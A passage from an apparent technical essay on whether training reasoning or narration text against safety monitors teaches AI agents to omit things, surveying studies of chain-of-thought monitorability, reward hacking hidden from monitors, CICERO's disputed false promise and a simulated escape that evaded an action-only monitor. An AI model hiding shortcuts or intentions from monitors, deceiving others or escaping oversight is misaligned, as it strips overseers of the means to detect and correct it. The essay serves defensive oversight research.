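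The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed this sort of evidence at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was working on it, but the company would have lost an early warning that the model had such goals. Redwood also noted that some of OpenAI's reassurances depended on unpublished information, so a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence would have no reason to accept them.

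Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a larger exposure at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was limited to operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

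The 8% measures exposure, not how much the reasoning changed, because a reward function can receive the reasoning without using it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible, but he does not think these accidents were the main cause. His explanation is that the models sometimes reason inside their answers and do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer, so rewards for good answers also shape the reasoning.

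In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI disclosed the grading afterward. Neither the company nor informed outsiders knew about it until somebody built a tool to search for it, so a builder should not assume a narrator's text is ungraded just because nobody has reported a problem.

### Why Google found a change and OpenAI did not

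The difference may partly be a matter of dose. A rough measure of the pressure on the text is

share of episodes exposed × effect of the text on the score × amount of training.

The effect of a 1.5% exposure also depends on how often the reasoning changed the grader's verdict and how many tokens the run contained. Redwood's reviewer pointed out that two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which could see the reasoning, could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. OpenAI's comparison would then be too coarse to detect a grader that changed its verdict because of the reasoning 1% of the time. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, up to 1.5 billion tokens (1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion) could have come from samples where the reasoning changed the grade. This is a tiny part of the run, but it may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published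 study of the question has used.

OpenAI ran further experiments to address this, deliberately applying pressure to properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded. These properties didn't change much under various amounts of training. All but one of the experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But training may affect some properties faster than others, and a rare admission of a bad motive is very different from a confident tone.

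The tasks and penalties also differed. Google's penalty discouraged text about shortcuts, so leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning could directly raise the model's reward. A grader that scores whether an answer is helpful may give much the same score whatever the reasoning contains, so the model would have little to gain by changing it. Anthropic's exposure was limited to three kinds of task, so any effect could be strongest in those tasks and hard to see in a test made up of others.

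The tests also differed in how likely they were to find a change. Google measured mentions of shortcuts in the run where the penalty had applied. Comparing 50 shortcut episodes from the start with 50 from the end would usually be enough to detect a fall in disclosure from 88.8% to 63.6%, which is about three standard errors at that sample size. OpenAI used a general score. To detect the loss of a statement that used to appear in one transcript in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 transcripts for even a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in an unchanged model. With only 1,000 transcripts, there is a 37% chance that an unchanged model would not produce it.

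The models may also have differed in how well they could control their reasoning text. OpenAI has published a benchmark of how well models follow instructions about that text, and Cheng reports that Gemini models generally do better on it than OpenAI's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every other model current in October 2026, though the benchmark did not yet exist when Google released the model. A model with more control might respond faster to the same penalty, but no one has tested this by giving the same penalty to models that differ only in control.

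Google's and OpenAI's findings can therefore both be right. In one small run, a penalty aimed at a particular subject reduced disclosure of that subject, while light, unfocused exposure to grading produced no large general change. Training a narrator on a safety monitor's verdicts is much closer to the first case.

Redwood suspects that small accidents of this kind matter less than spillover from training on the final answers and inheritance from earlier models, whose outputs OpenAI sometimes uses to train new ones. If an earlier model had learned to leave something out of its reasoning, a later one could learn the same omission even if its own reasoning text was never penalized. The same could happen to a narrator whose builder fine-tunes it on an older version's narrations.

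### Uninformative reasoning without a penalty on the text

Yan and Hewitt trained two versions of each starting model on the same prompts, scoring only the final outputs. One version was trained with a reward that matched the task, and the other with a faulty reward that favored something else. Any difference between the two versions' chains of thought would then come from the reward.

The researchers used two other tasks besides the word-limit task. In one, the model divided a preference score between a Gemini response and a Claude response that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward always favored Gemini. The other was coding, where the faulty reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

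The versions with the correct reward produced the unwanted behavior in 5% of responses on average, compared with 87% for the versions with the faulty reward. The monitor that missed most of these responses was a separate language model. It read the task and the reasoning but not the output, and judged whether the monitored model was pursuing something other than the stated task.

One of the paper's measures multiplies two rates: how often the monitor flags a model with the faulty reward, and how often it doesn't flag a model with the correct reward. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17, worse than a coin flip, because it hardly ever flagged anything. Replacing an older, weaker monitor with this one had raised the average by only 0.12. The change did not help at all in the preference task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned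 which company's model had written a response.

Yan and Hewitt deleted the word limit from the prompt to test whether the reasoning text had followed the prompt because its instructions conflicted with the rewarded behavior. Disclosure did not improve overall. The score fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, which tended to list many topics to cover and so gave the monitor a hint that a long response was coming.

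The researchers also took reasoning from the trained models and had the original, untrained model continue from it. In the word-limit task, reasoning that never mentioned exceeding the limit led to overlong responses almost as often as reasoning that stated this aim, because its long list of topics was enough to produce them. The text helped produce the behavior but gave a monitor little evidence of the aim, so reasoning text isn't necessarily informative just because the model uses it.

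The study makes Google's comparison run more valuable, because without that run we couldn't rule out that the fall in disclosure was a side effect of the task reward. Yan and Hewitt recovered much of the lost disclosure by training again with some prompts that described the reward.

### What has protected reasoning text so far

A language model often can't solve a problem without writing out the steps in its chain of thought. Leaving out those steps then lowers its task reward, which works against any penalty on the text. In the earlier payoffs, this need makes k, the cost of misdescribing, larger. Redwood draws a related distinction between a model's need to write something down and its propensity to do so when it could manage without. The group expects training against the text to change mainly the propensity.

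Models have also been bad at controlling what they write while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often they wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

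Larger models had better control over their reasoning text, but control got worse when a model reasoned for longer. In a small open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, control dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. Models showed slightly more control when told that somebody was monitoring them. OpenAI cautioned that obeying a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what a model could do if it had its own reasons to conceal something. It also warned that low control would not protect the text from direct optimization pressure. Thousands of small training updates can make a model more likely to omit something even if it can't omit it when instructed to.

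By the end of 2026, both protections were weaker. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning text, whereas reinforcement learning had reduced it in the March study. The effect must therefore depend on the model or the kind of training, so a builder can't count on more training to make the text harder to control.

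The same work found that models need the text less when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that every leading lab should publish its own figures. Labs want better prediction for its own sake, so this protection will probably keep shrinking even if no lab ever grades a chain of thought.

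The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reached similar conclusions in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties they track are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the institute's figures, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

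Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute found this only under explicit instructions and did not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes Astra as both more capable and harder to monitor.

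Reading a model's reasoning is hard to replace with watching only its actions. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than one that read the reasoning. In one of the institute's simulated tests, where the monitor checked actions but not reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected environment without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a prerelease version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try.

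### What carries over to a narrator

A narrator that writes after a separate planner has chosen a plan may have neither protection. Leaving something out of the text cannot make the finished plan worse, so k is close to zero unless the builder rewards accuracy.

The poor control that OpenAI measured is also specific to reasoning. Its researchers separated instructions about the reasoning from instructions about the visible answer, because models are already trained to change the answer. A narration is a visible answer, and a short one. Both OpenAI and the UK institute found that reasoning is hard to control partly because it is long. Even recent models have difficulty keeping one subject out of tens of thousands of words, but the robot's narrator only has to keep the yard out of a line or two.

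The accidents also exposed reasoning text to grading in only 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and that text may have had little effect on the scores. A builder who trains a narrator on the monitor's verdicts exposes its text in every episode, and the text may be the only thing that determines the score. OpenAI's failure to find a clear effect therefore gives that builder little reassurance.

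How far the language-model results apply to an agent depends on how it is built. A narrator with its own weights gains nothing from the planner's shortcut, and the delivery reward does not shape its text unless the trainer applies that reward to it. Otherwise, the problem that Yan and Hewitt found would not arise through the narrator's training. A penalty that reaches only the narrator leaves the planner unchanged, so it would not cause the rise in shortcuts that Google saw.

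| Arrangement | Could the action depend on the text? | Could the task reward change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the action | Yes, if the planner relies on it | Yes, if the trainer applies it to the text |
| Text after the action, separate weights | No, unless the planner later reads it | Only if the trainer applies it to the narrator |
| Shared weights | Yes, if the text comes first and the action relies on it | Yes |

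An agent with shared weights most resembles the models in these studies, so Google's result and Yan and Hewitt's are direct warnings about it. A text-first agent's reliance on its text could offer some protection, but the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested changed their paths little when someone rewrote their reasoning. The topic lists in the word-limit task are another reason for caution, because text can steer an action without including what the monitor needs to know.

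Under a penalty like Google's, a narrator that writes after the planner has finished should disclose less, as the model did in Google's run. The size of the drop is much less certain, though there is some reason to expect a larger one. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, possibly because it had to work some of them out in writing. The robot's planner doesn't need the narrator's text to work out the route through the yard, because it does so before the narrator writes anything.

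## What happened in systems that pair text with a separate planner

Several research groups have built agents that describe their actions or plans in words, and have then filtered or rewarded those descriptions. Most rewarded text that agreed with the action, whereas the delivery robot's safety staff would penalize text that reveals something unwelcome, so the results apply only indirectly to the robot's problem. In some of these agents, one network produces both the text and the movements.

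### CICERO's message filter

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once, and their promises are not binding. Meta's CICERO plays the game with a planner that chooses moves and a dialogue model that writes messages to the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

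The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do, then chooses a move for CICERO. The dialogue model receives this move and a plausible move for the recipient, and writes a message that fits both. To train the dialogue model to use these moves, the researchers labeled messages from human games with the moves they seemed to refer to. Filters then discard some candidate messages, such as those that make no sense or don't fit the planned moves.

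One filter did favor messages that protected the plan. It estimated how the other players would respond to each candidate message and discarded those that made CICERO's planned move less valuable. For example, if CICERO planned to attack England, a message that revealed the attack would let England defend, so the filter would remove it. This selection puts optimization pressure on the messages without any training. A similar filter on the delivery robot would discard "crossed the loading yard" if it might lead the staff to lock the gate.

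Meta's researchers said that CICERO's messages matched the moves it was planning when it wrote them, and that it sometimes changed its plan afterward. Peter Park and other researchers later disputed its honesty, pointing to a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then assured England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Someone who sees only the messages and the final moves can't always tell a changed plan from a false promise. A timestamped plan log would let a builder compare each message with CICERO's plan at the time.

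### Alpamayo-R1 and its two trajectories

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) is one of the four driving models whose paths changed little when Manalu and colleagues edited their reasoning. Its language backbone takes in camera images and writes a few sentences about what the car should do and why. A separate action network then produces the trajectory by refining random numbers over five or ten steps into accelerations and curves for about the next six seconds. This network receives the backbone's stored internal state for the images, the car's recent motion and the written reasons, so information from the cameras can reach it without passing through the words.

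During training, the backbone also generates its own trajectories as 128 special tokens after the reasons, which lets the trainer treat words and motion as a single sequence. On the road, the car runs without these tokens because generating them would take 222 milliseconds, compared with less than 9 for the action network, and would lengthen the whole cycle from 99 milliseconds to 312.

NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments of recorded driving to train the backbone to write reasons. People checked about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The labelers used only the two seconds of video before the decision to identify its causes, then used the next six seconds to determine what the car did. The explanations are an observer's careful accounts of somebody else's driving because, as in the 2018 driving system, nobody could supply the network's own reasons.

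Reinforcement learning then added three rewards. The first was a score from a large reasoning model, which was given a camera image, the reference explanation and the new explanation. It graded from 0 to 5 how well the new explanation matched the reference in behavior and causes. The grader had no access to the computation of the model being trained, so it could not assess whether the explanation described that computation.

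Another reward comes from a fixed rule that checks whether the stated maneuver matches the trajectory. Software turns the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then looks for the intended maneuver in the text. The reward is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering. It is 0 if they don't, or if the software cannot extract a known maneuver from the text. The last reward, for trajectory quality, penalizes distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

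NVIDIA does not explicitly state which trajectory the rule checks during training. It is probably the one the backbone outputs as tokens, because the paper gives easier reinforcement learning as a reason for having the tokens. The car follows a separate trajectory, which the action network produces using the backbone's internal state. Improvements to the backbone may therefore carry over, but text that agrees with one trajectory may not agree with the other. A builder using this design should also run the rule on the trajectories the car follows.

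NVIDIA tested combinations of the rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Critic's grade (0–5) | Match between text and path (0–1) | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Text critic only | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text critic and rule | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
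| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With the critic alone, the explanations earned much better grades but matched the car's path less often. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to the failure that someone building a narrator should worry about. However, the critic rewarded explanations for resembling a good one and did not penalize disclosure. NVIDIA reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so chance may explain part of the difference.

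Adding the rule more than repaired the damage, and the trajectories also became more accurate. But the rule checks only what the car does, so the stated cause can still be wrong. "Slowing for the pedestrian" passes whenever the car slows, even if the network was reacting to a shadow. Only the critic grades the stated cause, and it does so by comparing it with an observer's account. The delivery robot's explanation, "continuing straight because the way ahead is clear", could satisfy both the rule and the critic if whoever wrote the reference account did not know that the yard was closed.

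### Whether the car needs its reasons

Training on reasons improved Alpamayo-R1's driving. In difficult scenes, a model trained on reasons and trajectories had a 12% lower trajectory error than one trained on trajectories alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17%. These results don't show that the model uses its reasons while driving, because learning to write them also changes the internal state that the action network takes as input. Manalu and colleagues' edits suggest that much of the benefit may come from that change.

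A study of a newer version, Alpamayo-1.5, gives further evidence that the model's stated reasons can fail to match its driving. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) ranked each small part of the backbone by its estimated contribution to predicting the reasons and, separately, the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of the backbone's 36 layers but diverged after that.

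They then removed 24% of the model's parameters, keeping the parts of the backbone that mattered most for the text. The model lost much of its ability to drive. Its trajectory error, measured on the best of six attempts, nearly doubled from 0.842 to 1.584 meters. But it could still predict its old explanations fairly well. When given the original model's explanations, it assigned each successive token a probability of about 73% on average (a geometric mean), down from 84%. It did this despite losing much of its ability to understand a scene. On a test of questions about driving scenes, it scored only 30.2, while a model that always answers "yes" would score 37.6.

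When the researchers kept the parts of the network that mattered most for driving, the error rose only to 1.008 meters, but the average probability of the text fell to about 56%. This shows that even a backbone used for both driving and text has parts that matter much more for one than for the other. A monitor's penalty on the text might change those parts unequally, but the experiment did not test this, because the researchers removed parts of the network and did not train it under a reward.

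### An audit of 200 explanations

Foutter and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning improves Alpamayo's explanations along with its driving. They ran the model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes from a public set of unusual driving situations. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared these judgments with the accuracy of the trajectories.

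The trajectory's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version's explanation was better, but it also improved when the earlier version's was better and when neither fitted the scene. When the two versions gave similar explanations, accuracy along the road improved about as much with poor explanations as with good ones. The researchers call the link between explanation quality and improvement in driving inconclusive.

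The audit divides 200 scenes among six categories, so some comparisons rest on few cases. It also measures whether good reasons go with good driving, not whether the reasons are faithful. For example, a driver who misreads a sign and honestly reports what they thought it said gives a bad but faithful reason. Still, the audit shows that a more accurate path is no evidence of better reasons, so a builder has to measure the reasons directly.

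### Five checks for consistency

The researchers then trained a driving model of their own. A single network writes a description of the scene, a justification, a maneuver such as "yield, keep lane", and 24 waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the next six seconds. It has no separate action network, so it tells us about shared weights more than about a narrator with its own. They defined five checks on each output:

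1. The description of the scene matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The maneuver follows from the justification.
4. The waypoints carry out the maneuver.
5. The waypoints do what the justification says.

The last check compares the waypoints with the justification itself, which can catch a mismatch that the third and fourth checks miss. For example, a justification might call for a full stop while the maneuver is "yield", which is close enough to pass the third check. If the car only slows a little, that may count as yielding and pass the fourth, but the last check would catch the missing stop.

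The researchers did not apply the second check as they had defined it. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label examples as consistent or inconsistent, and told it to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written description. The labels therefore do not show whether the justification follows from the description.

The mathematical argument extends the strictest form of a text-first policy, described earlier, to every step. In this ideal model, the scene description depends only on the image, the justification only on the description, the maneuver only on the justification and the waypoints only on the maneuver. Let R be 1 for a pair that is consistent and 0 for one that is not, and multiply the five values:

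F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

F is the product of the check scores, so it is 1 only if every check passes. Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that an ideal model always has F = 1 if the checks make no mistakes. In such a model, everything relevant in a later step must have come through the steps before it, so each pair of steps agrees. Consistency is therefore necessary for this kind of faithfulness, and a single failed check is evidence that a model is not faithful in this sense.

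The proof assumes that a step generated from the previous one also agrees with it in meaning. This rules out a planner that reads "turn right" and always turns left. Such a planner's action would depend entirely on the text but still fail the fourth check. A failed check could therefore mean that the planner ignored the text or that it misread the text, and a builder would want to know about either.

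Consistency is not sufficient, however. The researchers argue this in words rather than giving a formal proof, but one counterexample is enough. Suppose the delivery robot's planner picks the yard route from its map, and the narrator then writes a description, a justification and a maneuver to suit:

- *Scene:* An open gate leads to a clear paved lane.
- *Justification:* The lane is clear, so the robot can go ahead.
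- *Maneuver:* Go straight.

The robot goes straight, and all five checks pass. The text did not influence the route, and it omits the one fact the safety staff need, that the yard is closed. Experiments that change the text and observe the planner can test whether the text influences the route.

### Training on the five checks

To use the checks as a reward, the researchers needed a grader that could score every output during training. They assembled 40,000 examples, half of which contained deliberate errors, made by swapping fields between examples or having Gemini rewrite a field. The rest were existing annotations and a driving model's outputs. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check and excluding ties. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels. Its accuracy averaged 87%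 when consistent and inconsistent examples counted equally.

The driving model's reward had three equally weighted parts. One penalized distance from the human driver's path, and one rewarded the correct format. The third was the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five consistency probabilities. Because of the logarithms, one very low probability outweighs several high ones. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.0.

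The researchers compared this reward with several others, starting from the same model each time. They trained on drives in the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | All five checks pass | Scene matches image | Waypoints match maneuver | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 6.12 m |
| Trajectory accuracy only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 4.17 m |
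| Resemblance to a reference | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 4.28 m |
| Text that predicts the model's own path | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 5.55 m |
| Own text preferred to swapped text | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 4.20 m |
| Pinocchio and trajectory accuracy | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 4.32 m |

The model trained with Pinocchio passed all five checks in 61.4% of scenes, compared with 43.4% for the model trained on trajectory accuracy alone, but its trajectory error was 3.7% higher. On about 15,000 scenes from the United States, the pass rates were 64.8% and 47.4%, and the Pinocchio model's error was 3.0% higher.

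Part of the gain may come from the models learning to match Gemini's judgments, since Gemini both labeled the data behind the reward and scored the final models. Nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one check, so a builder could not treat such a model's explanations as a dependable record, and even consistent explanations can leave things out.

Training on trajectory accuracy raised consistency by 15.7 points, although nobody rewarded the text. Most of the improvement came from checks involving waypoints, while descriptions of the scene improved by less than four points. Better paths were probably easier to reconcile with the stated maneuvers. In contrast, the reasoning of Yan and Hewitt's language models became uninformative under a faulty task reward. The difference makes sense if the task reward for driving is compatible with an honest description. Driving like a careful person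 is consistent with writing "yield to the cyclist", but the delivery robot's planner earns its reward by doing something that the safety staff object to.

The reward for resembling a reference used the same grading scale as Alpamayo-R1's critic. Rewarding resemblance alone had weakened the match between text and path in Alpamayo-R1, but here the match between maneuver and waypoints rose from 60.1% to 78.3%. One likely reason is that this grader was also given the human driver's waypoints and the model's own, while the instructions for Alpamayo-R1's critic covered only the text. The models and data also differ, so this is only weak evidence for showing a grader the plan as well as the words.

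### The reward that lowered consistency

The result of 25.0% needs careful reading, because it could seem to show that rewarding informative text backfires. That reward did not ask whether the text helped to predict what the human driver did. It asked whether the text made the model more confident in the path it had itself chosen:

reward = tanh(10 × [log p(own path | scene, text) − log p(own path | scene)])

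The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The reward is positive when the model gives its own path a higher probability with the text than without it. The formula doesn't require the path to be good or the words to have their usual meaning. If the delivery robot's narrator wrote "a quiet trip" whenever the planner crossed the yard, the phrase would predict the yard route very well and the robot would earn the reward, but the staff would learn nothing. The model could also raise its score by becoming worse at predicting the path without the text.

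The reward formula may also have left the model little to learn. If the text raises the probability of the entire path by only 22%, the difference in logarithms is 0.2 and the reward is already 0.96, so making the text more informative adds almost nothing. The experiment does not distinguish between these possible causes. It is a reason not to let a model be the only reader of its own explanations, but it has little bearing on a reward based on what an independent reader can predict.

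The reward that used swapped text came closer to testing whether the text influenced the path. It compared the model's confidence in its path after its own text with its confidence after text supporting a different maneuver. Consistency reached 43.9%, almost the same as when the reward was trajectory accuracy alone. So rewarding sensitivity to the text was not enough to produce text that made sense of the scene and the path.

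### Sixty-six altered scenes

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the models would detect a new hazard and respond to it in both words and motion. They had Gemini add a hazard to the images of 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car driving against traffic or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's outputs on the original and altered images. It gave separate scores for the reasons, for the waypoints and for whether the two were consistent with each other and with the hazard. Only the top score counted as a success.

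| Model | Reasons respond | Waypoints respond | Reasons and waypoints agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to resemble a reference | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on trajectory accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers describe the result in the last column as 1.6 times Alpamayo's score, but that is about five successful scenes against three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other columns are more informative. The Pinocchio model, which was trained specifically for consistency, changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its reasons clearly identified the hazard and stated a fitting response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to a hazard but the text did not adequately report this.

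None of the models had seen computer-generated images in training, and the researchers warn against using these figures to measure driving ability. The models also only planned paths from still scenes, and never had to plan from the results of an earlier decision. Still, the nine scenes are a direct example of a path responding to something its explanation leaves out, even though no one had penalized the explanation for mentioning it.

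### Changing the action or changing the words

When text and action disagree, a trainer can remove the disagreement by changing either one. If the delivery robot drives through the yard and its narrator writes "took the ring road," the trainer can change the route so that the robot stays out of the yard, or change the sentence so that it reports the trip through the yard. A reward that checks only for agreement scores both changes the same.

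CoRAct, a training method for robot arms, changes only the action. The agent in *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) first writes a short, mostly numerical text. It gives the direction and distance of the next movement, the rotation, whether the gripper should close and where it should end up in the camera image. An action network then uses this text to turn random numbers into a movement.

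After ordinary training, the researchers froze the text model and the action network, then trained only a small network that chooses which random numbers the action network starts from. For each situation, it tried eight starting points. One part of the reward measured how closely the resulting movement matched the text. For the other part, an image model predicted what the camera would show after the movement, and a detector checked whether the gripper had reached the stated position. The training text came from recorded demonstrations, where a fixed procedure could work out the correct description. The agent follows its own text only once it is in use.

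The difference between the stated and actual change in position fell from 0.401 to 0.171 centimeters. Agreement about the gripper rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. The arm's success rate also rose slightly, from 47.5% to 51.8% on one set of tasks and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another.

A further test gives better evidence that the text steers the arm. When the arm got into difficulty, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the text and let the action network carry out the new version. Success at inserting a flower rose from 26% to 66%. Without CoRAct's extra training, the same kind of correction raised it from 24% to 52%. Corrections from another model therefore changed what the arm did in both cases, and they seem to have worked better after the extra training.

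This tight link was possible partly because the text is close to a motor command. "Move three centimeters left and close the gripper" leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it gives no reason for moving left. The researchers leave extending the method to subgoals and long plans to future work. A delivery robot trained this way could more reliably follow whatever route its text model wrote, whether that was "take the ring road" or "take the yard".

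*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model for road construction zones in which training can change either the text or the path. A single network with 8 billion parameters writes its reasons, then one of five steering labels, then a path of 15 points. The reinforcement learning reward is 1 if the path's average curvature matches the label, 0.5 if the direction is right but the sharpness is wrong, and 0 otherwise or if the output is in the wrong format.

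Agreement between the label and the path rose from 80.2% to 100.0%. Before this training, the most common mismatch was a straight path labeled as steering left or right. The model could fix this mismatch by bending the path or by changing the label to "go straight". The paths changed, since the average error over all 15 points fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels and the collision rate fell from 11.5% to 7.0%. Over the first ten points, the error rose slightly, from 3.52 to 3.64 pixels. The labels may also have changed, and these results do not show how much of the new agreement came from changes to the paths and how much from changes to the labels.

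The perfect score also does not show whether the reasons are accurate. Like the format rewards described earlier, this reward requires a passage of reasons but does not depend on its content. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agreement can be an effective training signal when the reasoning accurately describes the intended direction. Their reward enforces agreement with the direction, but the accuracy of the reasoning depends on earlier training.

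| System | What the reward compares | What the training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | Text with a reference, maneuver with path, path with a human driver's | Text and path |
| Model trained with Pinocchio | Image, text and path with one another, path with a human driver's | Text and path |
| WorkDrive | Steering label with path | Label, path and, through shared weights, the reasons |
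| CoRAct | Reference text with the movement and its predicted result | Movement |

A builder can choose whether training fits the text to the action or the action to the text by freezing one of them. If the text is an instruction that somebody has approved, it makes sense to freeze the text and train the action, as CoRAct does. A text-after narrator needs the planner frozen and the text trained, because it is supposed to report a plan that already exists. Training the planner to fit a false report might happen to improve its behavior, but the narrator's mistakes would then determine where the robot goes.

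### The pressure these experiments left out

None of these studies gave a monitor the narration and then trained the agent to avoid the monitor's suspicion. Their driving and robot-arm tasks also had no defined shortcut that the agent had an incentive to hide. It is therefore impossible to calculate a disclosure rate from their results or to tell whether penalizing disclosure would have lowered it. CICERO's filter did select messages that protected a plan, but it selected among finished messages and did not train the dialogue model.

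They also did not train a narrator with its own weights while keeping the planner fixed. Alpamayo-R1 has a separate action network, but it reads the backbone's internal state. A penalty on Alpamayo-R1's reasons would change the backbone, which could change the car's path even if the action network's weights stayed the same. The earlier result for a frozen planner therefore does not apply to this design.

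No one combined a reward for consistency with a penalty for suspicious text. Doing so would probably discourage outright lies about the maneuver. But when the robot goes straight through the yard, "went straight" matches its path and gives the monitor nothing to flag, so training with both the reward and the penalty could still favor that sentence over one that mentions the yard.

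## Keeping the narration out of the reward

The most direct way to avoid teaching a narrator to omit things is to stop rewarding and penalizing what it writes. Monitors can still read the narration, but the trainer no longer receives their verdicts. The best evidence for this is Google's comparison run, in which a language model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the company excluded the reasoning from the penalty. For a narrator with its own weights, the support is theoretical. A builder can start by changing what the judges see, which is the simplest measure.

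### What the judges see

Three of the four judges on the delivery robot's list need to change. The text monitor should send its flags to the safety staff instead of the trainer. Customers should rate each delivery before the app shows them the narration. The engineer should choose which version to install by its crossing rate in the position record, not by the weekly flag rate. The delivery timer never used the text, so it can stay as it is.

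Deleting the narration from a grader's input is often not enough, because the grader can still get it from the full transcript of a trip, another model's summary of the trip, or the folder where the robot saves its reports. If a grader needs to know what happened, the builder can give it the position record and the plan log instead.

### Which weights a score can change

Sometimes a single reward has to cover a whole episode, for instance because one network writes the text and the movements in one sequence. The trainer can then mask the narration, which means leaving its tokens out of the update. With A for the advantage, the update has two parts:

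update = A_move × (change that makes the movements more probable) + A_text × (change that makes the narration more probable)

Ordinarily, both advantages equal the advantage of the whole episode. If a quick trip through the yard has an advantage of +0.8, the trainer makes the movements and whatever sentence accompanied them more probable. A mask sets A_text to zero, but in a network with shared weights, training on the movements can still change the text as a side effect.

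A mask does not stop a score that enters the loss directly, like the probe score in Zhou and Tao's experiments. For that, the builder needs a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training software treat a value as a constant, so that no correction passes back through it. A builder worried about the planner might put it in the wrong place, where the planner's state enters the narrator. Text scores then can't change the planner, but they can still change the narrator, so only the words can adapt to the monitor. To protect the narration, the stop-gradient has to come between the score and the narrator's weights.

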